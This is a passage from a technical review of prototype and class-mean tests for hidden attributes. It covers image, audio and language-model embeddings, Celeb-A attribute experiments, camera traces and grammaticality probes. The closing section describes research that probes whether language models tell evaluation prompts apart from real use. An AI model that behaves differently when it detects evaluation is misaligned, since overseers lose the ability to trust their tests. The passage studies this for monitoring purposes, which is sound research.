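The other manipulation, inflation, multiplies every deviation by the same large factor. As the factor grows, the class mean becomes a negligible part of each embedding, yet accuracy levelled off at 39.2%, far above the 0.1% expected by chance. The deviations themselves must therefore carry information about the class. In 93% of classes, images varied more along their own class mean than along any other. An image with a large positive deviation along its own mean scores highest for its own class, so it is classified correctly however large the inflation. An image with a negative deviation is assigned to another class. If deviations are symmetric, about half are negative, so a plateau of this kind can't rise much above 50%. When the researchers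 rotated the clouds before inflating them, accuracy fell to chance.

They repeated the measurements on twelve models, including these six:

| Model | Task | Unedited | After rotation | Unlimited inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 1,000 image classes | 85.5% | 100% | 39.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1,000 image classes | 79.2% | 99.9% | 7.7% |
| SSLAM | 310 sound classes | 62.8% | 99.9% | 6.7% |
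| CED | 310 sound classes | 62.8% | 100% | 6.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 320 masked words | 76.7% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 320 next words | 55.0% | 100% | 10.1% |

The rotation result holds in every case. The plateau under inflation is always above chance (about 0.3% for the sounds and words), but DINOv3's plateau of 39% is unusually high.

Larger models can also be more accurate without forming tighter clusters. In the Qwen3 family of language models, the average spread grew slightly, from 1.98 times the length of the class mean in the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 2.20 times in the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy rose from 41% to 57% as the variation shifted away from rival class means.

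Some of the errors are specific to class means. A max-margin linear classifier trained on the same data was more accurate by 4.7 percentage points on average for image encoders, and by 12.1 points for models that fill in masked words. Avidan and colleagues do not identify what extra structure the linear classifier uses in the masked-word models.

### From a thousand classes to one attribute

Part of this carries over to a yes-or-no attribute, but the 39% plateau does not, because the means of two balanced classes are opposite vectors. Variation along one mean is therefore also variation along the other, and any deviation that helps in one direction hurts in the other. If this variation were inflated without limit, accuracy on a symmetric cloud would fall to chance, or 50%.

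Rotation should still remove nearly all errors in a space with many coordinates if the class means are accurate, as they can be with ImageNet's roughly 1,300 images per class. Prototypes in a few-shot test are noisy, and rotation does not remove that noise. In the earlier worked example with a signal of 0.2 and 50 directions of variation, removing the overlap completely would raise 5-shot accuracy only from 86% to 94%, according to the published equation.

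The errors also have a different origin. On ImageNet, a class competes with a few similar or co-occurring classes, such as leopards with jaguars and king crabs with plates. A single class was the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's images, and about 14 classes covered 90%. A test for glasses has only one competing class, faces without glasses, so the variation that pushes a photograph across the boundary comes from other attributes, such as pose or age. The language experiments are even less like a test for a hidden attribute, because they tested for the word that the model had to predict.

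### An encoder that discards attributes

Rotation can leave an attribute present but hard to read from class means. Ren and colleagues instead built a problem in which an encoder loses attributes altogether. Each input has ten yes-or-no attributes. A random matrix assigns every attribute a vector of 30 numbers, and an input is the sum of the vectors for the attributes it has, plus a little noise. In each episode, an input is positive if it has both of two chosen attributes.

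A linear encoder was trained as a prototypical network on 30,000 episodes that used only the first five of ten attributes. With 20 examples per class, it scored 100% on new episodes with those attributes and 51% on episodes with the other five. The encoder had ten output coordinates, enough to keep all ten attributes, but its weights mapped the five unused ones almost to zero.

In a small support set, an attribute unrelated to the label is rarely equally common among the positive and negative examples. The two prototypes then differ along that attribute too, which puts some queries closer to the wrong prototype. An encoder that maps the attribute to zero avoids these mistakes, and it loses nothing in training because no training label depends on the attribute.

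A second version of the problem supports this explanation. Each input had exactly one attribute, and each episode required telling two attributes apart. The remaining attributes were absent from every example in the episode, so erasing them would not have helped the encoder. The encoder again scored 100% on the training attributes, and this time it scored 99% on the new ones.

A frozen encoder can lose an attribute in the same way, even if its developers never used prototypes. For example, training a face encoder favours weights that suppress the effect of glasses. If the suppression were complete, the embeddings would contain no information about glasses, so prototypes would score 50% and no other classifier could do better.

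Real encoders seem to stop well short of that. Terhörst and colleagues could still predict glasses accurately from face embeddings, and Ren and colleagues found only a partial loss when they tested photographs. Their synthetic problem is fully linear and its attributes are independent, which they name as its main limitation. When attributes are correlated, an encoder that keeps a useful attribute also keeps some information about the others.

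In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) found a milder version of the effect with visual puzzles. They generated rows of three pictures that followed one of 40 rules, such as "constant shape", then trained four kinds of network on 35 rules and tested them on the other five. A network passed a trial if its embedding of a sample row was nearer to its embedding of a row with the same rule than to that of a row with a different rule, which amounts to a 1-shot prototype test.

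During training, the embeddings of the unseen rules moved increasingly into the low-dimensional subspace that the trained rules occupied. This compression increased the separation between unseen rules but left fewer directions of variation. All four networks still performed above chance. One likely reason is that the unseen rules recombined familiar parts. For example, a network might have learned "constant number" and "OR shape" before it was tested on "constant shape".

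The training objective also affected accuracy. The most accurate network had an error rate of 22.7% on unseen rules after training with the prototypical-network loss, but 16.2% after training with a loss based on the signal-to-noise formula. An encoder trained specifically for prototype classification is therefore not necessarily the best one for a prototype test of a new property.

### Equal computation, unequal variance

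An encoder can also use an attribute without error yet represent it so weakly that a few-shot test barely detects it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature is the value of one bit, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other bits is odd. The features are independent and have separate outputs, and the networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

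The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only around 5%.

These shares translate directly into the quantities that govern a prototype test. If a feature is present in half the inputs and its class means are a distance ‖d‖ apart, the difference between the means contributes ‖d‖²/4 to the total variance. A feature with variance share s therefore has the signal

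S = 4s / (1 − s).

The signal is 4 at a share of 50% and 0.21 at a share of 5%. The class means are about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one.

The consequence for a few-shot test is severe even if the two features lie along perpendicular directions. Suppose they take 50% and 5% of the variance, and the rest is spread so thinly over other directions that it can be ignored. A 5-shot test for the hard feature then works perfectly if the easy feature happens to be equally common among the positive and negative support examples. That is the case in about a quarter of random draws. In nearly all other draws, a surplus of a single example is enough to make the test sort the queries by the easy feature, which gives 50% accuracy on the hard one. The average works out as follows:

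| Shots | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 63% |
| 20 | 100% | 74% |
| 100 | 100% | 92% |
| Exact means | 100% | 100% |

Someone who ran only the 5-shot test might conclude that the network barely encodes the hard feature, although it reports that feature without error.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both features by shifting the activations along each feature's difference-in-means direction in turn. Shifting along the easy direction flipped the network's answer about the easy feature for every input and left its answers about the hard one unchanged. Shifting along the hard direction did the reverse, except when the shifts were extremely large. Smaller shifts were enough to flip the answer about the hard feature because its class means are closer together.

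Reducing the dimensions before a test can make a feature harder to detect. With only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on the hard one until at least four directions were kept. New classifiers trained on the activations, with labels that both features predicted equally well, relied mostly on the easy feature when both were highly predictive.

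The researchers compared networks by the pattern of distances among their activations, a method called representational similarity analysis. Two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed easy ones. Results were similar with cosine distance, so switching to another distance is not an obvious remedy.

Part of the imbalance between easy and hard features comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn the easy feature first, and training on the hard one first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which can spread the feature's variance over different intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when the hard feature was trained first and the analysis included the variance from all these patterns.

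Rare features had smaller variance shares than common ones, partly because a feature's contribution to the variance depends on how often it occurs. If the class means differ by d, a feature present in 10% of inputs contributes 0.09‖d‖² to the variance, compared with 0.25‖d‖² for one present in 50%. This part of the difference doesn't affect a prototype test on balanced examples.

The bias does not always favour the simpler feature. Networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the harder one. ResNet image networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though they learned colour first. In another set of image tasks, the differences had almost vanished by the last hidden layer. A researcher therefore can't correct a low score by estimating how complex the attribute is.

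*ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding the shortcuts that image classifiers rely on, still defines a concept's true importance as the share of variance in the activations that is produced by changing the concept. In the bit-string networks, the easy feature would rank far above the hard one by this definition, although each determines exactly one output.

### The same function with a different geometry

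The mismatch can go further, because many internal geometries can produce identical outputs. Suppose a hidden layer has the geometry of the earlier brightness example, where the prototype test scores 54%. If we change the network so that the first coordinate holds the difference between the two, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change, every output stays the same, but the prototype test with exact means scores almost 100%.

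Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this freedom in two-layer linear networks. They found that similar representations don't imply similar functions, or vice versa. Robustness to noise in its weights forced a network to adopt a task-specific representation, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in its inputs did not. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the question to nonlinear networks and also identifies constraints under which a feature's strength in the representation reflects its importance to the computation. A prototype score can't show whether a trained encoder satisfies such constraints.

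Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use a feature at every step even though its internal values are deliberately unreadable. This is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason learned networks tend to use more readable formats.

### Natural attributes

All these experiments depend on knowledge that isn't available for natural attributes. Lampinen and colleagues made their features independent, so each had its own share of the variance. Glasses, age and sex are correlated in real photographs, and variance that two of them share can't be assigned to either. The researchers also knew that the network computed both features, because they trained it to output them. There is no such assurance for an attribute the model was never trained to output, so a faint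 signal could come from a feature the model uses or from a by-product it doesn't use.

The experiments also can't show how often such mismatches occur. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of image networks trained on ImageNet, which found that simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. Strength and importance may therefore match more often in ordinary networks than in networks built to separate them.

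In ordinary language models, the layer where two categories are most clearly separated is sometimes not the layer where interventions most affect the output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found this mismatch in how models represent numbers on either side of a change in the number of digits. The relevant computation took place in earlier layers, where the separation was still forming.

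## Tests of visual attributes in frozen image encoders

In 2020, Ren and colleagues measured how well natural attributes can be read from the embeddings of real photographs. Their study, revised in 2022, also supplied the eyeglasses task described earlier. The encoders are now outdated. For faces and shoes, they used twelve-layer networks and 84 × 84 pixel images. The comparisons are still useful because they applied class means, nearest neighbours and logistic regression to the same embeddings, using attributes that were not used in the encoder's training labels.

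### Faces, shoes and objects

Their largest collection, Celeb-A, contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They dropped 13 labels that were either ambiguous, such as "attractive", or poorly classified even by a network trained on them, such as "oval face". They used 14 of the remaining attributes for training, including smiling, sex and eyeglasses, and 13 for testing, including hats, lipstick, moustaches and narrow eyes.

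Zappos-50K has just under 50,000 pictures of shoes, with 40 training attributes and 39 test attributes such as material, fastening and toe shape. ImageNet-with-Attributes has 9,600 pictures of objects, with 11 training attributes and 10 test attributes, seven of which are colours.

For each episode, a program picked one or two attributes at random. The positive examples had all the chosen attributes, and the negative examples lacked at least one. A task could be "wearing a hat" or "wearing a hat and lipstick". The two-attribute tasks are harder than an ordinary prototype test because a negative example may still have one of the two attributes.

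The encoders differed mainly in their training:

- The *supervised* encoder learned to predict the training attributes.
- The *identity* encoder, for faces only, learned to recognise the person.
- The *prototypical network* learned from episodes built on the training attributes.
- The *self-supervised* encoder used no labels. Its training method, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and moves their embeddings together, while moving the embeddings of different pictures apart.
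- The *fine-tuned* encoder started as the self-supervised one and then learned to predict the training attributes.
- The *oracle* encoder learned to predict all the attributes, including the test ones.

For ImageNet-with-Attributes, Ren and colleagues downloaded a SimCLR encoder trained on all of ImageNet. SimCLR and the fine-tuning step each add a few layers on top of the encoder during training, and the researchers removed these layers before testing. On the Celeb-A validation episodes, keeping two fine-tuning layers lowered 20-shot accuracy from 83.9% to 79.7%.

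### Why regression does better than class means

The 20-shot accuracies on the test attributes, each uncertain by about half a percentage point, were as follows:

| Encoder and pictures | Nearest neighbour | Nearest class mean | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Celeb-A | 75.3% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Self-supervised, Celeb-A | 75.7% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned, Celeb-A | 77.3% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
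| Oracle, Celeb-A | 78.8% | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Self-supervised, Zappos-50K | 85.2% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Self-supervised, ImageNet-with-Attributes | 69.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Class means are more accurate than nearest neighbours in every row, because averaging twenty examples cancels some of their peculiarities. The same was true of newer encoders in *FungiTastic* (2024), a benchmark of fungus photographs. It compared the two methods on embeddings from CLIP, BioCLIP and DINOv2, though for DINOv2 the difference was only half a point.

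Logistic regression gains about two more points on faces and shoes. A simple model shows how such a gain can arise. Suppose an embedding has 40 coordinates, each equal to the true value (0 or 1) of one attribute. The attributes are independent, and each is present in half the photographs. In a test for hats, the two prototypes differ by exactly 1 on the hat coordinate, which contributes +½ or −½ to a query's score. On the other 39 coordinates, the true class means are equal, but the prototypes differ by chance. With n examples per class, each of these coordinates adds noise of variance about 1/(8n) to the score.

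At five shots, the standard deviation of the total noise is therefore about √(39/40) ≈ 0.99, twice the contribution from the hat coordinate, and the accuracy is only 69%. Accuracy rises to 84% at twenty shots. A rule that used only the hat coordinate would make no mistakes, but the nearest-prototype rule also weights the other coordinates by the accidental differences between the two groups of examples.

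Logistic regression can reduce those weights. Ren and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. When the inputs were the true labels, the penalty raised 20-shot accuracy on validation episodes from 95.8% to 98.2%. The benefit was smaller with real embeddings because they do not give each attribute its own coordinate. For the self-supervised encoder, the best penalty raised accuracy from 79.2% to 80.2%, and a penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 78.3%.

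Regression outperformed class means by the widest margin, 4.5 points, with the oracle encoder. This fits the simple model, since training on all the attributes probably makes the irrelevant ones more prominent too. These disturb the class means more, but a classifier that selects its inputs can still find the relevant attribute.

On ImageNet-with-Attributes, regression's lead nearly disappears. The study does not test why, but its other measurements suggest that the embeddings contained less information about the attributes for regression to use. When the researchers fitted classifiers without the few-shot limit, the self-supervised encoder's average AUROC on the test attributes was 95% for faces but only 81% for these objects. Colour may be part of the reason, because SimCLR changes the colours of its image copies and rewards embeddings that ignore colour. *Substance or Style* (Rashtchian,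 Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) found that SimCLR embeddings were fairly insensitive to hue, saturation and brightness. If the useful variation is faint, forty labelled examples may not be enough to find better weights than the class means.

### The ceiling set by ambiguous examples

Even a perfect encoder would have scored below 100% on these tasks. When Ren and colleagues gave logistic regression each photograph's true attribute labels instead of an embedding, it scored 91.1% on Celeb-A at five shots and 98.2% at twenty. On Zappos-50K, it scored 97.7% at five shots and 99.8% at twenty.

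The inputs contained all the necessary information, so the errors came from the examples, which sometimes fit more than one attribute. Suppose the task is "hat and lipstick", each attribute appears independently in half the images, and a negative example lacks at least one of them. A random negative then lacks a hat with probability 2/3. All five negatives lack a hat with probability (2/3)⁵, or 13%, in which case "hat" alone explains every label. The same is true of "lipstick", so a simpler rule fits all the examples in about 26% of 5-shot episodes. With twenty shots, this happens in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

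Even a one-attribute task is sometimes ambiguous, because an unrelated attribute can match the labels by chance. An unrelated attribute that is present in half the photographs matches all ten labels of a 5-shot support set with probability 1/1,024. With 39 such attributes, at least one matches in about 4% of support sets.

At five shots, the self-supervised encoder scored 73.5% on faces, 26.5 points below perfect. The reader with the true labels, whose score sets the ceiling, also lost 9 points, so ambiguity can explain roughly a third of the encoder's shortfall. At twenty shots, ambiguity can explain only about 2 of the 20 missing points, so most of the loss must come from the embedding or from the classifier not making full use of it.

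The 91% is not a strict upper limit, because a classifier programmed to expect one or two attributes per task could use the same examples better. Class means would probably do worse, as the 40-coordinate model suggests. In a prototype test, a researcher who already knows which attribute to test can also avoid some of the ambiguity by choosing positives and negatives that match in sex, age and expression, so that the prototypes don't differ in those attributes by accident.

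### Training attributes and new attributes

Supervised encoders did much better on attributes they had learned to predict than on new ones. The 20-shot results on Celeb-A show the difference. The prototypical network used class means and the others used logistic regression:

| Encoder | Training attributes | Test attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 87.1% | 75.1% |
| Supervised | 88.3% | 78.9% |
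| Self-supervised | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| Oracle | 87.9% | 89.2% |

The self-supervised and oracle encoders did slightly better on the test attributes, so those attributes were not harder in themselves. The likelier explanation is that, as in the synthetic attribute problem, training favours an encoder that ignores attributes on which no label depends. Self-supervised training favours this less, because almost any visible attribute helps to match two copies of the same picture.

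This control works less well on the object pictures, where the self-supervised encoder's score also fell, from 76.4% on training attributes to 71.3% on test attributes, about as much as the supervised encoder's. A drop of that size can therefore occur without supervision.

Even on faces, supervision weakened the new attributes without erasing them. With classifiers fitted to many labels, the average AUROC on the test attributes was 92.6% for the supervised encoder, 93.2% for the identity encoder and 95.1% for the self-supervised one. A network with random weights reached 80.0%, so these attributes can be partly read from the pixels alone. A hat, for example, changes the colours at the top of a picture. An AUROC of 80% would therefore be no evidence that training had taught an encoder anything about hats.

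Of these encoders, the identity encoder is the most similar to the face recognition systems in the earlier examples. At twenty shots it scored 77.5% on the test attributes, about halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

A new attribute may also be easy to predict because it correlates with a training attribute. In Celeb-A, for example, knowing a person's sex makes it easier to guess whether they are wearing lipstick. Ren and colleagues measured this with a transferability score. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts a test attribute of a photograph from the labels of its training attributes, without the image. The score is the AUROC of that prediction on held-out photographs, averaged over the test attributes in an episode.

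They then divided the attributes into training and test groups in 100 random ways and ran 600 episodes on each division. The higher the transferability score, the more accurate the fine-tuned encoder was relative to the self-supervised one. Supervised training alone also did relatively better when the score was high, but for most divisions it did worse than training without labels.

A high transferability score for a hidden attribute means that an encoder may pass the prototype test without representing that attribute. For example, if sex predicts lipstick well, an encoder that represents only sex can pass a prototype test for lipstick. Researchers can calculate the score from the labels alone, before computing any embeddings.

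### Whole categories are easier

Accuracies of 75–85% are low compared with the results for whole object categories. Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested it on pairs of categories from 1,000 others. The nearest-prototype rule was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each category and 98.6% with five.

Two baselines tested how much of this accuracy comes from training. At five shots, the same network with random weights averaged 56%, and class means computed from raw pixels averaged 66%. Simple differences in colour and background therefore partly separate many categories, but the trained encoder removes nearly all the remaining errors. Networks that classified their original categories better also learned new ones better, with a correlation of 0.92 across architectures. Training the encoder on category labels was not essential, since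 SimCLR and CLIP embeddings also gave high accuracy.

Categories are easier to detect than single attributes, mainly because they differ in many attributes at once. A coati differs from a numbat in its snout, tail, markings and usual surroundings, while a person wearing a hat and a person without one may be alike or different in every other respect. In the 40-coordinate model, the squared distance between the class means for "hat" is 1, and the other 39 attributes give each class a total variance of 39/4 = 9.75, so the signal, which is the ratio of the two, is about 0.10.

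Suppose each of two categories fixes 20 of the attributes and leaves the other 20 free, and the categories have opposite values on 10 of the fixed ones. The squared distance between the means is 10 and the total variance is 5, so the signal is 2, about twenty times the signal for the hat. A 1-shot test scores 99.9% for the categories and 59% for the hat.

Categories also make the task less ambiguous, because categories such as coati and numbat don't overlap. In addition, the encoder's training labels teach it to separate categories, while a hidden attribute often varies within a category.

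The gap of roughly twenty points does not measure the effect of these causes alone, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including network size, image resolution and amount of training data. Categories can also be hard to tell apart when they are far from what the encoder learned. Karania and Maul (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, applied class means to a frozen vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They used five classes at a time, so guessing would score 20%. With one example per class, accuracy was 93.3% for bird species, 62.1% for types of land in satellite images and 28.4% for types of skin lesion. Five examples per class raised accuracy for lesions only to about 39%. Two kinds of lesion may be alike in nearly all the features that help predict ImageNet labels, which would make them a similar case to faces with and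 without hats.

### Class means on newer encoders

In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) returned to Celeb-A with class means and larger encoders. They tested all 40 attributes on five encoders trained without labels, two on Celeb-A itself and three on ImageNet, including I-JEPA, a large vision transformer. They balanced the two classes for each attribute.

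They first whitened the embeddings using the covariance of all the embeddings together, rather than the within-class covariance used in the method described earlier. This requires no attribute labels. In the whitened space, the class-mean direction and the best linear regression direction are the same. If the attribute is coded as Y = +1 or −1 and F is the centred, whitened embedding, linear regression multiplies the average of Y·F by the inverse of the covariance of F. Whitening makes that covariance the identity matrix, so the weights are the average of Y·F, which equals half the difference between the class means.

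With exact class means, least-squares regression no longer finds a better direction. How well the attribute can be read depends only on B, the share of the variance of Y that the best linear prediction explains. The squared distance between the class means is 4B, and the average within-class variance along the line joining them is 1 − B. If the classes are Gaussian with equal spread, the accuracy with exact means is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below √(B/(1 − B)), which is 69% for B = 0.2, 84% for B = 0.5 and 99.9% for B = 0.9.

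The measured B varied widely between attributes, so a single average over them, like those in the earlier Celeb-A results, hides large differences. B approached 1 for the most readable attributes. Its average over all 40 was lower, but still well above that of an untrained network. In few-shot tests, the error of the class-mean rule fell for every encoder as B rose and as the number of examples grew.

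The paper also proves a new upper limit on the few-shot error. Like the earlier limits, it is uninformative when there are few examples. One of its terms is (r − B)/m, where r is the number of whitened coordinates and m is the number of examples per class. With 64 coordinates and five examples per class, this term alone exceeds 12, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Whitening gives full weight to many directions unrelated to the attribute, and five examples per class are too few to average out the noise from all of them.

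Luthra and colleagues also offer a theory of which attributes remain readable. They analyse an idealised training method that makes the embeddings of two altered copies of a picture agree while keeping the embeddings whitened. Under this method, the best possible encoder keeps the properties that are most stable between copies. If training alters colours, a smile is likely to remain readable but hair colour may not. It is therefore useful to check which alterations an encoder was trained with before testing it for an attribute.

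### Camera, compression and style

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders for hidden attributes unrelated to what a picture shows, namely traces of the camera and of image processing. They gave each ImageNet picture a random processing setting and trained a linear classifier, rather than using class means, to recover the setting from the embedding. With the best encoders trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP and its relatives, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression (six options), sharpening (three) and resizing (three) more than 80% of the time. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

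The test for cameras had to be stricter because people photograph different subjects, such as birds and kitchens, with different equipment, so the subject can hint at the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each picture, which was enough to prevent the encoders from recognising the object, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. The classifiers could still identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera, with accuracy above 20% for all the picture-and-caption encoders and above 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

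Those results show that a linear rule can detect the traces, but they don't show whether pictures cluster by camera. A second measurement, on uncovered pictures, tested clustering more directly. In CLIP's embedding space, 70% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. A class-mean test for camera type would probably succeed more often on CLIP than on DINOv2, although nearest neighbours reflect local similarity and class means do not.

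These traces can also confound a test for another attribute. If all the photographs with glasses come from one website and all those without come from another, the prototypes may differ in compression as well as in glasses, and the score will reflect both differences.

In a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that the traces arise because camera and compression settings correlate with the content of training pictures, so an encoder can use them as clues. They trained ResNet50 networks on versions of ImageNet in which they controlled how closely a picture's compression setting followed its category. When the two were unrelated, a fitted linear classifier recovered the setting from the embedding only slightly more often than chance. As the relation grew stronger, the classifier became more accurate on compression and also on resizing, camera make and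 aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. In a separate experiment, training on copies with altered colours, blur and conversion to grey greatly reduced the traces.

Painting style is a harder case because it is partly content and partly the habits of individual painters. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) found that DINOv2 embeddings were much better for retrieving pictures with the same content than pictures in the same style. Rashtchian and colleagues had earlier trained small neural networks to recognise artificial style changes from embeddings. When tested only on styles absent from training, the networks were 86% accurate with CLIP embeddings but 29% accurate with those of MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

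In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) classified 320 paintings by a vote among the five nearest neighbours, rather than by class means or a fitted probe. The paintings came from four movements, with eight painters per movement and ten works by each. With CLIP embeddings, the vote was right about the movement for 87% of paintings. When Ashton excluded the painter's other works from the comparison, accuracy fell to 77% overall and from 71% to 51% for Surrealism. Accuracy at identifying the individual painter from the same embeddings was 47%, against 3% for guessing, so part of the accuracy on movements came from recognising the painter.

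The loss varied even among Surrealists. When each painter's own other works were excluded, only 10% of Miró's paintings and 20% of Masson's were closest to other Surrealists, compared with 50% to 80% for the remaining six painters. Averaging would reduce any one painter's influence on a prototype, but a prototype built from five support examples, mostly by Miró, would still represent Miró rather than Surrealism.

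## Tests of hidden properties in language model activations

With text, researchers can often separate an attribute from the habits of a single source, such as one painter or website, by writing the same passage twice, once with the attribute and once without. They also have to choose which layer and token to take activations from. The property may belong to the model's state instead of the input, such as whether the model treats a prompt as a test or which of two instructions it is about to follow.

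Marks and Tegmark introduced mass-mean probing in 2023. They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of a statement linearly, and that class means identified the truth direction better than other linear probes. Four studies from July to September 2026 used class means to test for other properties, mostly in newer models. Two also fitted logistic regression to the same activations.

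### Writing the examples in pairs

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tests whether six language models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. It uses a direction computed from only 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other has one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction is the average difference between the activations for the two prompts in a pair.

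The average of the differences equals the difference between the two class means, so pairing leaves the rule unchanged. Pairing does make the estimated direction less noisy, because whatever the two prompts share cancels. If the content of a prompt contributes nine times as much variance to its activation as all other noise, cancelling the content reduces the variance of the estimated direction tenfold. An estimate from 16 pairs is then as precise as one from 160 unrelated prompts per class.

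Pairing the labelled examples does not control for differences in content among the queries, or remove a difference that occurs in every pair. If all the positives mention an evaluator and none of the negatives do, the direction between the class means partly represents the word "evaluator".

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measured how much the prompt's wording matters. It paired each of several evaluation framings with each of several deployment framings, using the same task text throughout. Published studies report opposite trends in how the separation between evaluation and deployment changes with model size. Changing only the choice of framings reproduced both trends.

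Choosing a threshold is also difficult, because the midpoint between two sets of short, artificial prompts may not lie between real benchmark questions and real conversations. Heidari and colleagues mainly report AUROC, which needs no threshold. To calculate accuracy, they set the threshold on 400 other labelled prompts.

### Choosing a token and a layer

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations. Each activation can reflect only its own token and the ones before it.

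Li and Kim used the position just before an error as a control in their study of grammaticality. In the pair "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until the verb. Just before the error, their probes scored within three percentage points of probes fitted to shuffled labels. At the wrong word and at the closing punctuation mark, all 25 models they tested showed some sensitivity to grammaticality.

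Probes succeeded on more test sets at the punctuation mark than at the wrong word, but successful probes were more accurate at the wrong word. Fitting and testing on the same grammatical phenomenon, such as verb agreement, raised accuracy by 14 points at the wrong word and by less than 7 at the punctuation mark. The activation at the wrong word therefore seems to depend more on the particular kind of error, and the activation at the punctuation mark more on whether the sentence is grammatical in general.

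Li and Kim always used the final hidden layer, while most other researchers try many layers and report the best.

### How far grammaticality transfers

Li and Kim probed models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. In their first experiment, they fitted each probe to sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark in which each set covers one grammatical contrast. They counted a BLiMP set as a success if accuracy, averaged over 100 random fitting sets, was both significantly higher and at least five points higher than with shuffled labels.

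The share of test sets on which the probes succeeded ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94% for Qwen3-14B. This share can be high even when accuracy is modest. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly.

The probes did better when sentences were compared within pairs. The grammatical sentence then only has to score higher than its ungrammatical partner, so the content they share cancels in the queries too. Li and Kim compared the results with a standard behavioural test, which checks whether the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The probes were up to 13.4 points worse than this test in small models, but up to 6.9 points better in some large ones.

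A second experiment fitted each probe to a single BLiMP set and tested it on 40 sets, including held-out sentences from its own. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes applied to activations at the punctuation mark succeeded on 94% of the combinations of training and test sets. Across all models, excluding combinations in which both sets covered the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. A direction learned from one kind of error often detects quite different kinds, which is better evidence for a general representation of grammaticality than high accuracy on a single kind would be.

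Ungrammatical sentences are also usually less probable, so the probes might have detected low probability instead. To test this, Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Directions for grammaticality succeeded on 56% of tests on grammatical contrasts, but on only 11% of tests on other properties that make sentences more or less acceptable, such as plausibility and truth.

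How well probes transferred between languages depended on the model. The researchers fitted probes to English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. On the Llama models, these probes performed almost as well as probes fitted within each language, but on OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they performed much worse.

### Does the model treat the prompt as a test?

Grammaticality is a property of the sentence, so linguists can label it. Nobody has comparable labels for whether a model believes it is being evaluated, so researchers label prompts by their source instead. A successful probe then shows only that the sources are separable.

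Heidari and colleagues tested their 16-pair direction on 100 real conversations from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. They repeated the test on ten random draws of prompts. At the best layer, the direction's AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

The average AUROC of random directions is a weak baseline. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, so the average is exactly 0.5 on any test set, however much its two halves differ in style. The spread of individual random directions around 0.5 is more useful. Heidari and colleagues found little spread, but this shows only that an arbitrary direction does not separate the prompts, and a direction for length or formatting still might.

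Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) included mean-difference probes as baselines in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They used a set of 203 entries with questions such as whether Llama-3.3-70B was aware that it was being evaluated, and averaged the differences between activations for opposite answers. On a dataset of testing and deployment prompts, the resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions.

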